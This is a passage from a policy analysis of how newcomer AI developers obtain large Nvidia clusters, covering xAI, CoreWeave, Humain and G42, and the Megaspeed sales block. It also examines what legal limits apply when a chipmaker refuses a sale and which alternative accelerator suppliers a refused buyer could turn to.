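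Ellison's account suggests that money was not the obstacle. He and Musk were among the richest people in the world, and they still asked Nvidia for accelerators in person. Most newcomers can't get such a meeting, and it probably wouldn't help a developer that Nvidia distrusted.

### Colossus 2

By 2025 Nvidia treated xAI as an established customer. xAI bought a warehouse for its second Memphis cluster on March 7, 2025. Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025) found in *xAI's Colossus 2* that by August 22 xAI had installed about 200 megawatts of cooling there, enough for roughly 110,000 GB200 GPUs. By their account, a project by Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI took 15 months to reach a comparable stage.

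They also reported that Nvidia had allocated the GPUs to xAI before xAI had raised the money to pay for them. Nvidia had already bought shares in xAI in a December 2024 funding round, and it later took part in a $20 billion round, according to domain-b's *Musk’s xAI to Invest Record $20 Billion in Mississippi “MACROHARDRR” Data Center*. Nvidia may have made the allocation because of its shareholding, the success of xAI's first cluster, or both.

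After acquiring xAI, SpaceX reported in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it brought the first part of Colossus 2 online in 91 days. Counted from the purchase of the warehouse, that period would have ended on June 6, but the first racks that Ontiveros and colleagues could identify were there in July, so the company probably started counting later. SpaceX compares its build times with an industry benchmark of about two years for a 100-megawatt data center on undeveloped land, although both of its projects began with an existing building.

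### CoreWeave

CoreWeave started in 2017 as a cryptocurrency miner, so it already owned GPUs and knew how to find power for them when demand from AI developers grew rapidly. Nvidia reportedly invested about $100 million in it in April 2023. That August, in the middle of the H100 shortage, CoreWeave borrowed $2.3 billion with its H100s as collateral. By the end of 2024 it had more than 250,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to its March 2025 prospectus.

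Nvidia's $100 million investment in CoreWeave would pay for about 2,400 H100s at $42,000 each, or 1% of the GPUs CoreWeave had at the end of 2024. The loan would pay for about 55,000. The investment probably mattered more as a signal to lenders, who will accept undelivered chips as security only if they believe the chips will arrive.

CoreWeave also had a customer that lenders trusted, Microsoft, which accounted for 62% of its revenue in 2024. A neocloud can borrow against a Microsoft contract, whereas a developer buying chips for its own use has to persuade lenders that its models will make money. CoreWeave's order dates are private, so outsiders can't tell whether Nvidia moved it ahead of other buyers or whether it simply ordered early and kept securing financing.

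### Humain and G42

Humain belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. On May 13, 2025, Nvidia announced that Humain would buy 18,000 GB300s in the first phase of a plan to build up to 500 megawatts of data centers over five years. Nvidia still needed a US export license to ship the chips.

The Commerce Department announced its approval on November 19, 2025, about 27 weeks later. Humain and G42, an Abu Dhabi company, could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, or about 486 racks, if they met security and reporting requirements. The wait for permission alone was slightly longer than the longest GB300 lead time Taiwanese manufacturers were quoting a year later.

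The license capped purchases but didn't guarantee a delivery date, so Humain and G42 still depended on Nvidia's production and on having finished sites. The timing of approval also depended on the buyer. Microsoft said it received licenses in September 2025 to ship Nvidia chips to its own data centers in the United Arab Emirates, two months before G42 was approved to buy chips for the same country.

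### Why these buyers succeeded

| Buyer | Order or announcement | Delivery | Accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, Colossus | order date private; construction from about April 30, 2024 | running by early September 2024 | 100,000 |
| xAI, expansion of Colossus | order date private | between November 2024 and February 2025 | 100,000 more |
| CoreWeave | order dates private | in stages to the end of 2024 | more than 250,000 |
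| Humain | announced May 2025 | not before the license of November 2025 | 18,000 in the first phase |

The best-supported explanation is that these newcomers had sites ready for the chips. xAI could accept 100,000 GPUs within months because it had factory space and generators, while Tesla gave up its chips because it had no building ready for them. Kwanza Hall, who chaired the Atlanta agency that negotiated with X, told Mathews that companies were securing facilities so that they could sign contracts and line up shipments. A ready site lets a buyer take chips that others aren't ready for, though it doesn't increase the overall supply.

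An early order may have helped CoreWeave, but there are no dates to confirm it. There is even less evidence that prepayment helped. xAI raised $6 billion in May 2024, more than enough for $4.2 billion of chips, but construction had apparently begun before then, and it is unknown whether xAI paid Nvidia in advance. For Colossus 2, xAI had its chip allocation before it had the money to pay for it.

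A tie to Nvidia clearly helped CoreWeave, at least with its lenders. Such a tie explains less about xAI's first Colossus cluster, since Hetzner does not name Nvidia among the investors in xAI's May 2024 funding round. But xAI was attractive to Nvidia in other ways. Musk already controlled Tesla, a major customer that he expected to spend $3 billion to $4 billion on Nvidia's products that year. xAI also bought Nvidia's networking equipment and gave the company a famous project to advertise.

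### The buyers nobody hears about

These cases all come from companies that got chips, which makes it easy to overrate whatever they had in common. Suppose that ten newcomers obtain large clusters and all ten had a ready site. The value of a ready site depends on how many unsuccessful buyers had one too:

| Successful buyers with a ready site | Unsuccessful buyers with a ready site | Success rate with a ready site |
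|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 67% |
| 10 | 90 | 10% |

An outsider who sees only the ten successes can't tell these two situations apart. Unsuccessful buyers have reason to keep quiet, since they may still hope for chips and don't want to alarm their investors. Many go on renting, so if Colossus had failed, xAI would have looked like any other Oracle customer.

The documented delays mostly involve companies that eventually succeeded. In September 2023, TSMC's chairman said it could meet only about 80% of customers' demand for advanced packaging. If the shortage had been shared equally, every buyer would have received about 80% of its order, but Ellison's remark three months later suggests that xAI was getting much less than it wanted through Oracle. Tesla waited longer for 12,000 H100s because Elon Musk gave priority to another of his companies. Humain waited six months for its first GB300s because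 it lacked an export license.

None of these is a clear case of Nvidia turning away a qualified American newcomer, but that is only weak evidence that such refusals are rare, because a company would seldom announce that it had been refused. Nvidia's shortened list of authorized Asian customers shows that it excludes many buyers, at least where export rules give it a reason.

### What a distrusted developer could copy

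A developer that Nvidia distrusts could prepare a site before asking for chips, by buying an old factory, as xAI did, and renting gas turbines instead of waiting for a grid connection. But xAI has made turbines harder for others to rent. In September 2025 it accounted for 67% of the order book of Solaris, a turbine rental company, which had about 425 megawatts left to contract. The example site would need about half of that, and Ontiveros and colleagues expected xAI to take more. Turbines also bring local opposition, and more than 900 people signed a petition to shut down xAI's in Southaven, Mississippi.

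The developer could also order early and offer to pay in advance, though both depend on Nvidia accepting the order. The offer would remove any doubt that the developer can pay, but not concerns about how it will use the chips.

Taking over another buyer's place would be harder. Musk controlled both Tesla and X, and Nvidia recorded the exchange without any apparent objection. An unrelated developer would have to find a customer willing to give up its chips and then persuade Nvidia to redirect them, which Nvidia could refuse to do. Such a developer could not, by definition, have a relationship with Nvidia like CoreWeave's.

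xAI had one more advantage that a developer cut off by its cloud provider would lack. While it built Colossus, it went on renting from Oracle, and it trained Grok 2 on those rented chips. Under the middle case for an order placed in December 2026, a developer without rented capacity would have no accelerators at all until June 2027.

Obtaining one large cluster doesn't guarantee a newcomer more chips. SpaceX now owns Colossus and has rented all of its capacity to Anthropic since May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX admits it can't find enough chips for orbital AI yet* reports that SpaceX told investors it had no long-term contracts with its direct chip suppliers and bought all its GPUs through individual purchase orders. It therefore needs Nvidia's agreement for every new batch.

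## Refusing to sell: the chipmaker's choice and the government's order

A buyer that asks Nvidia for accelerators and gets none could be in any of four situations. Nvidia may take the order but serve the buyer later than other customers. It may set harder terms, such as full payment in advance. It may refuse to sell on any terms, even if it has chips to spare. Or the law may forbid the sale, whatever Nvidia wants.

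An outsider can't easily tell whether the chipmaker chose not to sell or the government ordered it not to, because the racks don't arrive in either case. Asking what would have to change for them to arrive helps distinguish the two.

| Act | What would get the buyer its chips | Who can bring that about |
|---|---|---|
| Serving the buyer later | time, more output or a better place in the queue | Nvidia and its suppliers |
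| Setting harder terms | money, information or a promise about use | the buyer, if it can meet the terms |
| Refusing to sell | a change of mind | Nvidia |
| Obeying a legal prohibition | a license or a new rule | a government |

The line between refusing a sale and delaying it or setting its terms isn't firm. Nvidia could refuse a buyer without announcing it, either by repeatedly moving the order to the back of the queue until the buyer gave up or by setting terms it knew the buyer could not meet.

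### Full payment in advance for the H200

In January 2026, Nvidia was requiring Chinese buyers of the H200, a GPU from the generation before Blackwell, to pay in full when they ordered, according to a Reuters report cited by Tom's Hardware in *Nvidia to demand full upfront payment for H200 GPUs from China customers*. Buyers could not change the configuration afterward, or cancel even if China's government banned the import. Nvidia had sometimes accepted partial deposits from Chinese customers before, but now it would take insurance or collateral instead of cash only in limited cases.

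Nvidia still wanted to sell, but on harder terms that made the buyers carry the risk of imports Beijing had not yet approved. Demand stayed strong despite the terms. Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s at about $27,000 each, or $54 billion in total, and Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock, enough for 35% of the orders. Nvidia still had to have the other 1.3 million made and could not deliver them before the second quarter, so some buyers also faced a wait. Chinese regulators had also asked some companies to pause their orders, which restricted buying rather than selling.

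The same terms would be harder on a new cluster owner than on a cash-rich Chinese internet company. In the middle case above, the racks arrive on average about 46 weeks after the order. A buyer that borrowed $5.4 billion to $6.3 billion at an assumed 10% per year, and paid when ordering instead of on delivery, would pay about $0.5 billion in extra interest, or roughly 9% of the price. By requiring full prepayment, the chipmaker would in effect be raising the price for buyers that could borrow and refusing to sell to those that couldn't.

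Terms can also restrict how a customer uses its chips. For example, Nvidia limits how much its customers can rent to Chinese firms, a rule that Downing (2026) describes in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* as a 51% non-Chinese quota. A cloud company can meet such a quota by changing who it rents to, but a developer that uses its own accelerators has no renters, so a comparable condition would have to concern the models it trains.

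### The investigation of Megaspeed

Nvidia's refusal to sell to Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is one of the few such refusals with a substantial public record. Megaspeed was a newcomer that took its present name in March 2023. Its assets grew from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026). In a letter to the Commerce Department, US senator Tom Cotton (2025) cited press reports that Megaspeed had accounted for nearly 2% of Nvidia's worldwide data center sales the year before.

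The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, after its monitoring found signs of possible diversion, which means moving chips to users or countries that US export rules don't allow. In May 2025, its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, US agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The Department of Justice (2026), which later took over the criminal investigation, published this timeline jointly with Commerce in mid-November 2026. The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports the timeline, including the departments' claim that Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025.

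### When Nvidia stopped selling

Nvidia's own general counsel, Tim Teter, has since contradicted that date under oath. The published accounts also disagree about why the sales ended.

| Account | When sales ended | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Cotton, October 2025 | summer of 2025 | Megaspeed stopped ordering when Malaysia and Singapore acted against smuggling |
| Nvidia's spokesman, November 2026 | June 2025 | none reported |
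| Commerce and Justice departments, November 2026 | June 2025 | none reported |
| Teter, December 2026 | October 2025 | Megaspeed denied Nvidia's staff full access to a site |

Teter told congressional investigators that he ordered the block himself. Nvidia had sent staff to check Megaspeed's facilities in Malaysia, and Megaspeed told them they couldn't open crates because the Malaysian government was inspecting the site. "Let's block them," Teter recalled saying, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia general counsel says he told Jensen Huang 'right away' about Megaspeed* (2026). He said he was sure only of the October block. As far as he knew, neither department had consulted Nvidia before publishing the June date, and he suggested that officials might have read that date in the press.

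October is the better-supported date because Teter, who gave the order, testified under oath and tied the decision to a particular event. The June date has two sources, but they may not be independent, because Nvidia's spokesman gave it to the Wall Street Journal about a week before the departments published it. Nvidia may also have done something less formal in June.

Nvidia's other statements complicate both versions. According to *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026), Nvidia told Bloomberg in mid-November 2025 that it had asked the US government whether it needed to cut Megaspeed off and had been told no. Stanciuc also relays a claim that in about August 2026 Teter gave a White House official a different reason for ending the business: the bad publicity around Alice Huang.

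If the government did give that answer, no order required the block at that point, so it was Nvidia's own choice and a refusal to sell in the strict sense. It seems to have needed little more than a decision by the company's chief lawyer.

### What Megaspeed kept and what it received later

By the time of the block, Megaspeed already owned a very large number of Nvidia GPUs. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* reports that the company had acquired more than 136,000 since 2023, worth $4.6 billion to $4.8 billion. That total may include chips that arrived after the block, but it would still be more than 118,000 without the later imports described below. Even the lower figure is over twice the example order and more than xAI had in its first Colossus cluster.

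There is no public record of how many of these GPUs were running after June 2025, but some probably were. In November 2026 Megaspeed's website still offered access to Nvidia's H100 and GB200 systems, and Nvidia's spokesman said that Commerce had allowed Nvidia to send Megaspeed parts and replacement components, which would be of little use if the machines were switched off. But Cotton's letter mentions a Malaysian data center where US officials found chips still in their boxes, and Stanciuc reports that Megaspeed's largest landlord has dropped it as a tenant, so it is doubtful that all 136,000 were ever in use at once. None of these accounts describes Nvidia or the US government switching off accelerators that Megaspeed already had.

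Megaspeed also imported at least 17,544 GB300s, worth about $787 million, in November 2025, according to Malaysian trade records cited in the Bloomberg investigation that Stanciuc relays. That is about 35% of the example order, and the chips arrived after the block, whether it came in June or October. They were probably new, since TrendForce had expected GB300 racks to ship in volume only from the fourth quarter of 2025. The timing also fits an October block better than a June one, because server makers could already have had the chips if Teter gave his order in October.

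The import records don't identify the seller, so they can't show that Nvidia broke its own ban. Teter indicated that Nvidia may not have told the server makers that supply Southeast Asia about the ban, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026). The committee's Republican majority, which has been very critical of Nvidia, wrote the summary. Sales through intermediaries have generally weakened chipmakers' refusals.

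Nvidia also had trouble establishing how many chips Megaspeed had. It told US officials how many Megaspeed had bought through hardware partners, but Bloomberg found that the count was 50,000 too low, an error as large as the whole example order. Nvidia told Washington that it had visited eight data center operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware. Teter acknowledged that Nvidia had not physically checked every GPU and could not rule out small-scale or later diversion.

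### Megaspeed's denials and Singapore's findings

Megaspeed says that its business is legitimate and lawful and that Alice Huang left on August 30, 2025. It also says it cooperated with US inspections, and it has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026).

Singapore's police found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed offenses connected with suspected false declarations over server purchases, but they warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role. Singapore has barred her from returning, and its investigations of Megaspeed and six other people continue. These findings concern honesty toward Singapore's own authorities and provide little evidence about whether anyone broke American law, because Singapore does not enforce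 other countries' unilateral export controls.

### From Nvidia's list to the government's

On November 23, 2026, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List, which names organizations that need a license to receive goods covered by US export rules. According to the rule, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026), the license requirement applies to all such goods, and officials will review applications with a "presumption of denial," meaning they will normally refuse them. Revell (2026), in *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*, describes the listing as a bar on US-made semiconductors. Shilov (2026), in *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, is less certain that the bar is complete.

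The department acted because of a "significant risk" of diversion, but it did not say that any diversion had been proved. Bot Mutiny found no report of criminal charges against Megaspeed. A government can therefore forbid sales to a foreign company on suspicion, much as a private seller can refuse to sell.

The listing turned Nvidia's refusal into a legal prohibition after 13 months, counting from October 2025, or 17 months, counting from June. Nvidia now needs a license to resume sales. Unlike Nvidia's own list, the prohibition also applies to AMD, server makers and anyone else who handles goods under US export rules, and breaking it is an offense. But Megaspeed had already acquired more than 136,000 GPUs, and requiring a license for new goods does not remove those.

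### Who at Nvidia can block a customer

Huang, the chief executive, and Teter have given conflicting testimony about when Huang learned of the block. Huang told the leaders of two House committees on December 1, 2026, that he learned of it "quite a bit later." Teter testified the next day that he told Huang "right away" and that Huang accepted it. Huang said he did not recall why Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed and that Teter was responsible for export compliance and for checking customers, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026). Teter said compliance was a companywide effort but acknowledged that the compliance department reported to his legal team.

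The disagreement matters more because Huang had a personal relationship with Alice Huang, who is not related to him. He testified that nobody at Nvidia knew about it, so it could not have affected what his staff told him. Investigators asked Teter whether Huang had wanted him to approach the US government about Megaspeed as a favor to her, and Teter replied that one "must consider the possibility." Teter's suspicion is not evidence of a favor, but it illustrates a risk for any system that relies on a chipmaker's judgment, since a few executives with their own interests may be making the decision.

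Nvidia has since added some controls. In November its board formed a committee on national security and export control, which will use independent outside experts, and the company created the post of chief compliance officer (Tatlow, 2026, *Jensen Huang is back for Nvidia—and for US national security*). The board also took advice from senior US officials before reinstating Huang. These changes should make it harder for one executive to protect a favored customer abroad. They are less relevant to an American developer that has broken no law, because the committee oversees national security and trade compliance, and such a developer may raise neither issue.

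### Rules that forbid a sale and rules that set priorities

Export rules are the US government's strongest power to make a chipmaker refuse a sale. They cover Nvidia's accelerators even though TSMC makes them in Taiwan, because the chips depend on American technology. The government can use them to block Nvidia's sales to most foreign buyers it distrusts. A delivery from a US warehouse to a US company's data center is not an export, so the rules don't normally stop it unless the seller knows that the chips will go abroad illegally.

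Chipmakers also have some influence over the rules that bind them. Teter testified that in early 2026 a senior Commerce official, Jeffrey Kessler, sent him draft security conditions for selling the H200 to China. Teter shared them with Chinese companies including Alibaba and ByteDance, collected their edits and presented their position on a call with US agencies. The buyers were helping to edit conditions meant to restrain them, which goes beyond the normal practice of consulting an industry before regulating it.

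The Commerce Department's January 2026 rule on the H200 also gave American customers a form of priority. It allowed officials to consider sales to China case by case if the seller certified that US supply was sufficient and that production for China would not take factory capacity from American orders. It also capped the amount going to China at half of what the seller supplied of the same product to US customers. Under that cap, Nvidia could fill Chinese orders for 2 million H200s only if it supplied 4 million in the United States.

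The GAIN AI Act, which the Senate included in its version of the annual defense bill in October 2025, would have gone further. Before exporting advanced chips to China or other countries under a US arms embargo, a company would have had to offer them to American buyers and certify that the export would not delay American orders. Nvidia opposed the bill and said the company never deprived American customers to serve others. Congress left the measure out of the final defense law that December. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026), two House committee chairmen called on Congress to pass export control legislation before the end of 2026, but they did not specify whether it should give American buyers priority.

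Such a law would help a new cluster owner less than its name suggests. It would put American customers ahead of Chinese ones but wouldn't set an order among American customers, who include Microsoft and Amazon. Nvidia had already excluded data center chip sales to China from its August outlook, so there was little supply bound for China to redirect. A developer that Nvidia had turned away might gain more than one that was waiting, because it could argue that Nvidia had an unfilled American order and so had no right to export. Whether that argument worked would depend on how the law defined a genuine order.

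The Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that Congress periodically renews, lets the president require companies to accept national defense contracts and fill them before other orders. Such a contract would usually push a newcomer further back in the queue. The act also lets the president allocate scarce materials for national defense. Using this power to keep accelerators from a particular American developer would be new, and the developer would very likely challenge it in court.

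State commercial law has a milder rule for emergencies. If an unforeseen event or a government regulation cuts a seller's capacity, the Uniform Commercial Code, which almost every state has adopted for sales of goods, requires the seller to divide what it has in a "fair and reasonable" way. This gives a newcomer with a contract some protection against receiving nothing, but it also lets a seller such as Nvidia reserve part of the supply for regular customers that have not yet placed an order. An ordinary shortage caused by high demand would probably not trigger the rule, and a contract can replace it with different terms.

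### When competition law limits a refusal

American law leaves a company acting alone mostly free to choose its customers. The Supreme Court recognized this freedom in *United States v. Colgate* (1919), except where a seller is trying to create or maintain a monopoly. In *Lorain Journal v. United States* (1951), an Ohio newspaper had turned away advertisers that also bought time on a new local radio station, and the Court held that this was an attempt to monopolize. A dominant chipmaker that cut off customers for buying AMD's accelerators would run a similar risk, which is one reason the inquiries into Nvidia's allocation matter.

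The *Lorain Journal* precedent is little help to a developer that Nvidia simply distrusts, because the newspaper's refusal hurt a rival, whereas Nvidia's would probably send AMD a customer. The Supreme Court has also been reluctant to order companies to do business together. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), it declined to extend a monopolist's duty to assist its competitors. A refused customer that doesn't compete with Nvidia would have a harder case than a competitor would, unless it could show that the safety concern was a pretext for punishing its use of rival chips.

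European law is stricter with dominant companies. In *United Brands* (1978), the European Court of Justice held that a dominant supplier can't stop supplying a long-standing customer that follows normal commercial practice and places ordinary orders. A new cluster owner has no such history, and an order for 695 racks is hardly ordinary. A later case makes a refusal on safety grounds harder to defend. Hilti, a maker of nail guns, had tried to keep customers from using other companies' nails and argued that those nails were unsafe. An EU court held in 1991 that a dominant company should not act on its own to eliminate products it considers dangerous, because that is the job of public authorities. A European developer would certainly cite this case, though the comparison is imperfect because Hilti was acting against competitors, not refusing a customer because of how it might use a product.

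Both bodies of law treat an agreement among sellers more harshly than one company's decision. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings, and the Supreme Court rejected public safety as a justification for restricting competition. Nvidia, AMD and Google might face the same objection if they agreed not to supply a dangerous developer. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes chipmakers could enforce a pause in AI development, because a developer refused by Nvidia alone could try another seller. A joint refusal would be much more effective but also much easier to attack in court. The government could reduce that risk by sponsoring the agreement, because the Defense Production Act gives companies a defense against antitrust claims for some agreements of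 this kind.

### Refusing a lawful American buyer on safety grounds

No general rule of American law requires Nvidia to sell to everyone who can pay. Before accepting an order, it could turn down a developer because it thought the developer's next model would be dangerous, or for almost any other reason. It could also say only that it had no capacity, which the developer would find difficult to disprove during a shortage.

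Once Nvidia has accepted the order, its contract limits what it can do. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, a buyer whose seller fails to deliver can buy substitute goods and claim the difference in price. If the newcomer found equivalent racks for 10% more, its claim would be $540 million to $630 million on the example order. If it could find none, it might ask a court to order delivery, which judges can do for unique goods and in some other circumstances. The contract could cap the damages or let Nvidia cancel, so the cost might be far lower. Refusing is still cheapest while the two sides are discussing a forecast, but Nvidia also knows least at that stage about what the buyer will do with the chips.

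The Megaspeed case gives some reason to doubt that Nvidia would later have good enough information. Diversion is fairly simple to check because it depends on where the chips are, yet Nvidia's count was off by 50,000 and its staff could not open the crates. Judging whether a training run is dangerous would require access to the developer's plans, models and safety tests, and Nvidia has no obvious right to these when a customer runs the hardware in its own building. Nvidia could demand access as a condition of sale, but that would be a harder term, and the developer could promise access and withdraw it after delivery. Nvidia could then withhold only the chips it had not yet shipped.

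A government agency or an independent evaluator could give Nvidia a better-informed judgment of a developer's safety. Nvidia might then decline to serve a developer that had failed a recognized safety test, much as a bank may decline a borrower with a bad credit report. The decision would still be Nvidia's unless a law required the refusal, and a competitor might take the sale Nvidia gave up.

It is unclear whether any chipmaker has publicly said that it would refuse a lawful American developer on safety grounds. Nvidia's executives have said they blocked Megaspeed over inspectors' access and bad publicity, not the danger of a customer's AI. Teter accepted that Nvidia has a responsibility not to ship to a server maker if it knows that the chips will go to a cloud company that is diverting them. That responsibility follows from export law, and extending it to a dangerous but legal training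 run would be a large step.

Huang seems unlikely to refuse to sell on his own initiative. In his testimony, he said repeatedly that he was not familiar with the military and national security uses of Nvidia's technology and would defer to the US government on them. If he also defers to the government on dangerous AI development, Nvidia would probably keep selling to an American developer until the government told it to stop.

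## Other chips and other sellers as a way round a refusal

Suppose Nvidia refuses in December 2026 to sell an American developer the 695 racks in the example order, and its server makers do the same. The developer can approach AMD, Google or Amazon, or pay a firm such as Broadcom to help design its own chip. Huawei also makes accelerators, mostly for China. With any of these chips, the developer would have to adapt software written for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. That can take months, although engineers can do much of it while they wait for the hardware.

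### AMD

AMD is the closest substitute because it sells accelerators outright, directly and through server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. Its newest system, Helios, is a rack with 72 MI455X GPUs, so 50,000 accelerators would again take 695 racks. *AMD, 데이터센터 매출 97%↑* (박, 2026) reports that AMD is increasing Helios production in the last quarter of 2026 and that Meta is testing early systems.

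AMD has far less to sell than Nvidia. Its data center revenue reached a record $8.5 billion in the third quarter, as Kovar (2026) reported in *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*. That figure includes server CPUs and is about 8% of Nvidia's data center revenue for roughly the same period.

AMD doesn't publish Helios volumes, but its revenue forecast allows a rough estimate. The company expects total revenue to rise from $13.4 billion in the third quarter to $17 billion in the fourth. If the whole increase came from Helios racks at $7.8 million each, Morgan Stanley's estimate for a Vera Rubin rack, AMD would ship about 460 racks, or 33,000 GPUs. The true number could be higher if AMD charges less than Nvidia, or lower if CPUs account for much of the growth.

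Other customers already have large claims on this output. OpenAI and Meta have each agreed to deploy up to 6 gigawatts of AMD GPUs over several years. Oracle planned to start installing 50,000 GPUs from the MI450 series, which includes the MI455X, in the second half of 2026. AMD also gave OpenAI and Meta warrants to buy its shares very cheaply as they take deliveries. *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (东方财富网, 2026) lists supply bottlenecks and the accounting for customer warrants among the main subjects of AMD's November earnings call.

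A newcomer would matter much more to AMD than to Nvidia. At Vera Rubin prices, the example order would equal 64% to 74% of AMD's data center revenue in the third quarter, compared with 5% to 6% of Nvidia's, so AMD has a strong reason to allocate racks to the newcomer. If Helios output doubled to 920 racks per quarter and it received 25% of them, delivery would take three quarters. Output could plausibly double, since it starts from a low base and AMD expects its revenue to grow by more than 80% in 2027.

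There is less evidence that AMD's chips can train a frontier model. The El Capitan supercomputer in California has more than 44,000 AMD accelerators, so AMD hardware can work at this scale, but the machine is mainly used to simulate nuclear weapons. In 2025 the AI company Zyphra trained a language model on about 1,000 GPUs, all from AMD. No leading developer seems to have announced training a frontier model mainly on AMD chips, so a newcomer who chose them would be taking a technical risk that an Nvidia buyer avoids.

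### TPUs outside Google's cloud

Google's TPUs have the best evidence of frontier training, since Google trains its Gemini models on them. Until 2026, most outside users could only rent them. In April, Alphabet announced in its *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026) that Google would deliver TPU hardware to "a select group of customers" in their own data centers, with most of the revenue to come in 2027. Ghoshal's *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* (2026) reports that the first deliveries took place in the second quarter. Google did not name the buyers.

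By October, Google had more than 100 significant TPU customers, and sales of TPU systems were "a meaningful contributor" to Google Cloud's growth, as Haranas (2026) reported in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*. Most of these customers probably still rent their TPUs. Google is also making TPUs available through Oracle and the infrastructure company Crux AI. Kitson (2026) reports in *Google unveils two new specialised AI chips* that two more models, the TPU 8tx and 8i Max, will launch in 2027. They are better suited to private data centers than to the cloud because they add features such as x86 processor cores and encryption, according to LeMagIT's *Puces IA : Google élargit sa gamme de TPU, pour les entreprises* (2026).

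Google doesn't publish how many TPUs it makes, but individual deals give some indication. In October 2025 Anthropic agreed to use up to a million TPUs, with more than a gigawatt of capacity due in 2026. Broadcom, which helps Google design TPUs, had $21 billion of orders to supply Anthropic with complete TPU racks. It disclosed the first $10 billion in September 2025 and planned to start shipping in mid-2026. With the same wait, a developer that ordered in December 2026 would receive its first racks in the autumn of 2027.

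Anthropic was already a large Google customer and Google owned part of it, so a distrusted newcomer can't count on the same treatment. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has said that infrastructure planning runs two to three years ahead, according to EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* (2026). If Google had to plan extra production for the newcomer, the first TPUs might not arrive until 2029.

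Google also reserves the computing it needs for its own frontier models before it serves anyone else. A newcomer would be a competitor, so Google might refuse to supply it for commercial reasons even without safety concerns. But a newcomer with a powered site could offer Google a place to put its chips. Pichai said in July that Google was increasingly placing TPUs in other companies' data centers to balance outside demand against its own needs (Haranas, 2026, *Google CEO On Gemini 4, Allocating TPUs, AI Models And Gemini Enterprise*).

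Software is becoming less of an obstacle to switching chips. Meta now serves AI models on TPUs using a version of a standard program that works directly with PyTorch, the most widely used AI framework, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers*. Most models need little or no rewriting. This applies to inference (running a finished model), but moving a large training run is harder.

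### Trainium and the return to renting

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on Trainium, Amazon's accelerator, so Trainium has also been used to train frontier models. Amazon expected Anthropic to be using more than a million Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025. But customers rent Trainium from Amazon's cloud rather than buy it. Under a program called AI Factories, Amazon will install Trainium in a customer's own building but still manages the equipment.

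Renting Trainium would give the developer accelerators but leave it exposed to another cloud cutoff. If it left the cloud because a provider suspended its account, Amazon might well have the same objection. Supply is also tight. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, wrote to shareholders in April 2026 that customers had reserved nearly all of Trainium3 and much of Trainium4, which was then about 18 months from broad availability. He added that Amazon might sell racks of its chips to other companies. That would make Trainium a real alternative for a new cluster owner.

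### A chip of its own

Instead of choosing an existing accelerator, a developer could design one with Broadcom, Marvell or a similar partner. The partner turns the developer's design into something a factory can make and arranges production, and the developer owns the resulting chips.

OpenAI's project with Broadcom shows how long it takes to develop a custom chip. In October 2025, the companies announced that they had been working together for 18 months and would start deploying racks in the second half of 2026, 27 to 33 months after the work began. On the same schedule, a developer starting in December 2026 would get its first racks between March and September 2029, provided that the design worked and TSMC had capacity for it.

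The cost is also hard to justify for one cluster. If design, software and testing cost $500 million, they add $10,000 per chip for a buyer of 50,000 chips, but $1,000 per chip for a buyer of 500,000. OpenAI is planning 10 gigawatts of its own accelerators, 46 times the power of the example site, so it can spread these costs over many more chips than a newcomer can. Google and Amazon took several generations to make their chips good enough for frontier training, so a first design may be more useful for inference.

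### Huawei's Ascend

American export rules make it almost impossible for a developer in the United States to use Huawei's chips. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that anyone using Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C or 910D without permission risked breaking those rules, because Huawei had probably designed or made the chips with American technology. The warning did not name the newer Ascend 950, but the same reasoning would probably apply. Chinese developers can buy Ascend chips outright, so Huawei matters mainly because it limits what American and Taiwanese companies can achieve by refusing to sell.

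DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, has shown that Huawei's chips can run a modern model for many users. On December 1, 2026, it released the code it uses to run V4.1 Flash on them, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026) reports that Ascend 950DT machines were already handling large volumes of live traffic. With inputs averaging about 98,000 tokens (pieces of words), half of the answers began within 277 milliseconds, and a single answer then arrived at about 138 tokens per second.

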